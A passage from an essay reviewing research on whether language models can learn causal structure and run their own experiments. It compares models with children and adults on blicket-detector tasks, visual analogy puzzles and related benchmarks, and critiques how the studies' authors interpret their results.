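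They then use language models to find out where each kind of learning is enough. If a model trained only on text can do something, text must contain what is needed to learn it. This half of the inference is sound, as long as the model learned only from text. Grammar is their best example. Language models write grammatical sentences, so the patterns in text must be enough to learn much of syntax.

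When a model fails, it may need contact with the world, but it may instead need more text, better training or a larger size. On the novel tools, scores ranged from 8.9% to 75.9% among models that had all learned largely from text. Yiu and colleagues noted that GPT-4 had also trained on images and human feedback, and that they couldn't tell what had made the difference. That uncertainty is a problem for their argument, because if more text was responsible, the earlier failures weren't evidence of a limit on what models can learn from text.

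*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), the preprint by the same three authors, did not include GPT-4 and called the models "much less capable than both adults and children". The published version, which added GPT-4, says only that the models were less capable than humans, and its specific comparison is between GPT-4 and adults. Its conclusion still describes large language models as "not innovators themselves".

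Choosing the teapot may not show innovation either. Many craft instructions suggest drawing around a cup or a plate, and many six-year-olds have done it, so a child or a model could succeed by remembering something similar. A proper test of innovation would need problems whose solutions neither had seen before, which is hard to arrange for a model trained on much of the internet.

The blicket detector was meant to be such a problem, but the published paper overstates the evidence. It says that "LLMs did not produce the correct causal overhypotheses from the data." LaMDA's low scores are consistent with that, but the 2022 results are not. GPT-3 and PaLM usually named the right rule when they had seen both, and PaLM twice got everything right with worked examples. It would be fair to say that the models were unreliable, especially about which blocks were blickets. The paper also says that four-year-olds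 discovered how the machines worked, although in the 2022 experiment nearly half the children stopped testing before they had enough evidence.

None of this rules out the claim that language models are cultural technologies, because that claim is mostly about what the models learn from and how people use them. A model could pass every one of these tests and still be a very good way to access what other people know. The scores are more relevant to the stronger claim that a model can only pass on existing knowledge, but they are weak evidence for it.

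### Visual analogies

A later test from the lab, *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), used pictures and included a newer model. Participants saw an object before and after a change, such as one toy becoming two. They said what had changed (the number), then how (one more), and then chose which of three pictures showed the same change in a different object. The changes involved colour, size, number, rotation and reflection. Guessing would give 25% correct answers on the first question and 33% on the other two.

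The researchers gave ten of these puzzles each to 42 children aged three to five, and the full set to 250 adults and four models. Adults were nearly perfect, and the children were well above chance. The best model, the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, beat the children at recognising that a colour or an orientation had changed, but was worse at applying changes in number and reflection to a new object. Telling the models the correct rule for the harder kinds of change did not reliably correct their errors. o1's difficulties were somewhat like people's, in that the puzzles it did poorly on tended to be the ones on which children made mistakes and adults took longer.

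Yiu and colleagues took the results as a sign of the limits of training on flat images and text, but flat images were enough for a program trained on the task itself. Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues made KiVA a guest track in *The Third Perception Test Challenge*, a computer vision competition held in 2025. In *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge*, the runner-up, jsalvasoler (2025), reported scores of 100% on the original puzzles and 95.9% overall, including harder versions. The network had 22.7 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

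It also needed about 1.3 million training examples, nearly all generated with KiVA's own code, while the children had one practice puzzle with feedback. A perfect score after that much practice isn't evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar rule from a single example, as a child can. It does show that KiVA can't measure this ability in a model trained on KiVA.

General-purpose models have also done poorly on visual puzzles from other research groups. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the best model tested on BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks, was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In one puzzle, it had to find the piece missing from a honeycomb, but it described the geometry in words and missed the exact outline.

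## Language models that run their own causal experiments

The lab's tests of language models on the blicket detector were all passive. Kosoy and colleagues told GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA what the machine had done and asked what followed from it. The scores measure how well a model reasons from evidence someone else has chosen, but not whether it would gather useful evidence itself, which is the ability Gopnik thinks can't be learned from text.

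Other groups have given LLMs active versions of the blicket task, in which the model chooses which experiments to run. A model can fail such a test by choosing poor experiments or by reasoning poorly about the results, so the most useful studies measure the two separately.

### A preference for disjunctive rules

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. On each move, the model put one object on the machine or took one off, and was told whether the light was on. It could make up to 32 moves or stop early. It then had to say whether each object was a blicket, and was scored as correct only if every answer was right.

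With eight objects there are 2⁸ possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so there are 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses. A program that always made the most informative next move solved every game, in about 13 moves under the conjunctive rule and 15 under the disjunctive rule. The language models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the conjunctive rule than under the disjunctive rule.

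GX-Chen and colleagues call this a disjunctive bias. They argue that conjunctive games aren't harder in themselves, since their program solved both kinds equally well. But a player that moved at random also learned less in the conjunctive games. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, random play failed to rule out about 64 of the 512 hypotheses under the conjunctive rule and 30 under the disjunctive one. GPT-4o, the best explorer of the models, left about 40 under the conjunctive rule and one or two under the disjunctive one. Some of the gap therefore comes from the game, because unsystematic testing rules out fewer hypotheses when the rule is conjunctive.

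A second experiment gives better evidence of bias because the researchers gave every model the same records instead of having it explore. These included the records of the program that had narrowed the possibilities to one. GPT-4o still did worse on the conjunctive games. In one failed game, it correctly noted that object 5 did nothing alone and that objects 2 and 5 together lit the machine. It then falsely stated that object 2 had also lit the machine alone, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. R1 was nearly perfect with the program's records, but its own exploration was sometimes worse than random.

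GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models a text version of the experiment in which Lucas and colleagues had found that children were more likely than adults to adopt a conjunctive rule. Most models answered like adults, favouring the disjunctive rule even after conjunctive training. The researchers took their human data from a 2017 study by Gopnik and others rather than testing people themselves. They suspect that the models learned the disjunctive bias from text written by adults, but did not test this.

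GX-Chen and colleagues' other comparison with children is less convincing. The models tried fewer combinations when the rule was disjunctive, whereas the children in Kosoy's free-play experiment tried about as many under either rule. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' bias. But Kosoy's ideal learner also needs slightly fewer tests for a disjunctive machine, so the models could equally have stopped sooner because they were efficient.

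### Writing the hypotheses down

If a model's trouble is that it gives conjunctive rules too little weight to begin with, one remedy is to make it consider more rules and treat them equally. GX-Chen and colleagues did this without retraining the model:

1. The model writes a set of different hypotheses as short computer programs, such as "the light is on if objects 0 and 7 are both on the machine".
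2. Each hypothesis gets the same weight, however likely the model thought it was.
3. The model chooses a move that should rule out as many as possible.
4. The computer runs each program against everything observed so far and deletes those that made a wrong prediction. If none are left, the model writes more.

With enough hypotheses, GPT-4o explored better, answered better and no longer did worse on conjunctive machines. But the new prompt told the model to consider rules that need either one blicket or all of them, while the original mentioned only "some hidden rule". The computer also took over the record-keeping that GPT-4o had got wrong in the failed game. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes from the effect of the equal weights.

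### Adults who choose their own tests

The adults in the 2014 experiment only watched. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether adults would do better if they could experiment. Gopnik is a coauthor, so the paper shows how her lab interprets a test in which language models run their own experiments.

The team recruited 306 adults and renamed the machine a "nexiom detector" in case any of them had heard of blickets. A third of the participants chose their own tests of the four objects and stopped when they liked. Another third each watched one of these explorers' tests and results. Everyone then judged which objects were nexioms and whether the rule was conjunctive or disjunctive.

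When the rule was conjunctive, 69% of the explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. Among the explorers, 82% identified the rule itself, compared with 69% of the observers; guessing would give 50%. Each observer had seen the same evidence as an explorer, so the explorers probably did better because they knew what each test was for.

The remaining participants proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Only 12% of them identified the right objects in the conjunctive condition, a smaller share than among people who only watched. Samiei and colleagues conclude that learners need to see the results of the tests they choose. The mismatch may also have confused people, which would explain why they did worse than the observers.

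These findings narrow the claim that children outdo adults. Most adults work out a conjunctive rule when they run the experiments themselves. The earlier advantage for children concerns what people infer from a few events an experimenter picked. Samiei and colleagues tested no children, and they too took their child data from the 2017 study, so this experiment doesn't show whether children would also improve by choosing their own tests, or whether they would stay ahead of adults.

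Six language models played the active version, 24 times under each rule. The table shows how often each learner got both the objects and the rule right.

| Learner | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who explored | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
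| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every learner did worse on conjunctive rules, but GPT-5 beat the average adult on both types of rule. In the conjunctive games it solved, it also used slightly fewer tests than adults did, 10.4 compared with 11.2. The 24 games were only six arrangements played four times each, so the size of GPT-5's lead is uncertain.

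Samiei and colleagues emphasise instead that the models fell short of the "top" humans on conjunctive rules. They define top humans as participants who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. They also say that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but the models did so in all 288 of their games, which left no passive score for comparison.

### Adding structure around a model

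Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, on machines with five objects. It solved every standard game, conjunctive or disjunctive, with no help beyond the instructions. The instructions described both rules, so the result doesn't show that the model would have thought of a conjunctive rule on its own.

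The researchers, all affiliated with the company Amigo AI, were more interested in what happens when a rule stops working. In their main condition, two objects together lit the machine. After the model had lit it a set number of times, the rule changed without warning. In the hardest version, the machine now needed three particular objects at once.

They added two kinds of structure. One was a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify the answer. The other was a monitor, a smaller model that read the recent history and scored how strongly it suggested, for example, that the rule had changed. If the score was high enough, the main model received a message about that possibility and a new stage for investigating it.

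| | Model alone | With plan | With plan and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, if the model saw evidence from after the change | 73% | 94% | 95% |
| Triggered the change, then answered before seeing any evidence of it | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 68% | 90% |

The plan helped the model find the three objects. Without it, the model's wrong answers after seeing the new evidence always named all five. But the plan didn't improve the model's overall score, because it also made the model more likely to trigger the change and then immediately answer with the old rule, a problem that the monitor mostly fixed.

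Alderete and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and AI in causal learning is partly due to how developers build the system around a model. Their experiment supports this for one model and one kind of change. It is weaker evidence that the system can revise its own assumptions, because the researchers wrote in advance the four possibilities the monitor could raise, including "the rule has changed". They acknowledge that the system selects among ready-made ideas rather than forming new ones.

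They also built a machine for which order matters. Such a machine would help to explain why children in free play kept trying the same blocks in different orders. With four objects, the model solved it 20% of the time alone and 30% with both additions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.276). The instructions still described the rule as either conjunctive or disjunctive, which gave the model a reason not to consider order. No children or adults played any of these games, so it is unknown whether children's interest in order would help them with this machine.

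### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

All these models had learned from far more than text prediction before they were tested. But in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued that a system could, in principle, learn to experiment without ever having done so, as long as it can act once its training is over. They compared this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook that describes earlier experiments.

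Their argument separates a method from its results. Suppose an expert faces many different causal systems and always begins by changing each variable in turn:

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ)

Here "do" means setting a variable by intervention rather than just observing its value. The expert intervenes first, then uses the results to reach a goal. A system that imitates the expert can easily copy the interventions because they are the same every time. When it carries out the same steps on a new causal structure, it gets information about that structure that its training data didn't contain. It still has to use the results correctly.

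To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate an expert's recorded actions on systems with five variables, A to E. In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly. They then let the agent act on new systems in which D was the main influence on E and asked it to make E as large as possible. The agent experimented, found that D affected E and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

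In systems with ten variables, the agent also learned to follow a cue about which five mattered and test exactly those five, including in combinations it had never seen experts test.

The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a written game, one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model could change objects to find out which feature did. It first saw four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features. It could then discover that the third feature was the right one, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

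Lampinen's agent discovered a causal link that was absent from its training data, which is a problem for the view that a model trained on text can only pass on what people already know. The lab's imitation learners had done badly on the blicket detector, but they had copied players that acted at random or stopped too early, whereas Lampinen's agent copied an expert that always ran enough tests.

There is still a good defense of Gopnik's position. The agent had to act to discover the link, as she would predict. The method of experimenting came from an expert, so in her terms the training passed on a cultural technique, much as schools teach children to change one thing at a time. The expert's data were also nearly perfect and effectively unlimited, and the systems were small. Lampinen and colleagues themselves say that active learning can be much more effective and that they expect it to produce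 more robust strategies. Even so, the fact that a system learned passively doesn't mean it can't discover anything new.

### Blickets as training material

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library of more than 100 kinds of puzzle, including a blicket puzzle, for training language models by reinforcement learning. A program generates unlimited new examples and checks the answers. The blicket puzzle, called "acre", lists the results of several tests, and the model must say whether another combination of objects will turn the light on, or that the results don't settle the question. In *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, Jain and Rappazzo (2025) trained a small model on ten tasks from the library and included the blicket puzzle among their examples.

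This makes high scores harder to interpret. Nothing in the papers shows that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 practised on these puzzles, but researchers can no longer assume that a blicket machine is new to a model, even under another name. The puzzle supplies all the evidence, so it trains a model to draw inferences but not to choose tests. Practice may also improve performance on other kinds of puzzles. Stojanovski and colleagues found that training a small model on logic puzzles raised its score on a separate group of pattern-finding puzzles from 11.6% to 24.9%.

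Passive versions have become too easy for the leading models. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) presents 19 kinds of task from developmental psychology as multiple-choice questions. It is intended for small models trained on child-directed language, because most of the tasks are trivial for the leading ones. A more informative test would use a machine with an unfamiliar kind of rule and leave the model to discover that its first list of possible rules is wrong.

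### Exploring without a set problem

These active tests all give the model a problem and measure how well the model solves it. Children often play without a set problem, and Gopnik is interested partly in how they look for things to find out. Kosoy's free-play experiment only partly captured this because the experimenter gave the children a question to answer, though they still decided what was worth testing once the light had come on. A comparable experiment would give a language model a detector with no question or score, then record whether the model tested anything and what it tried to find out.
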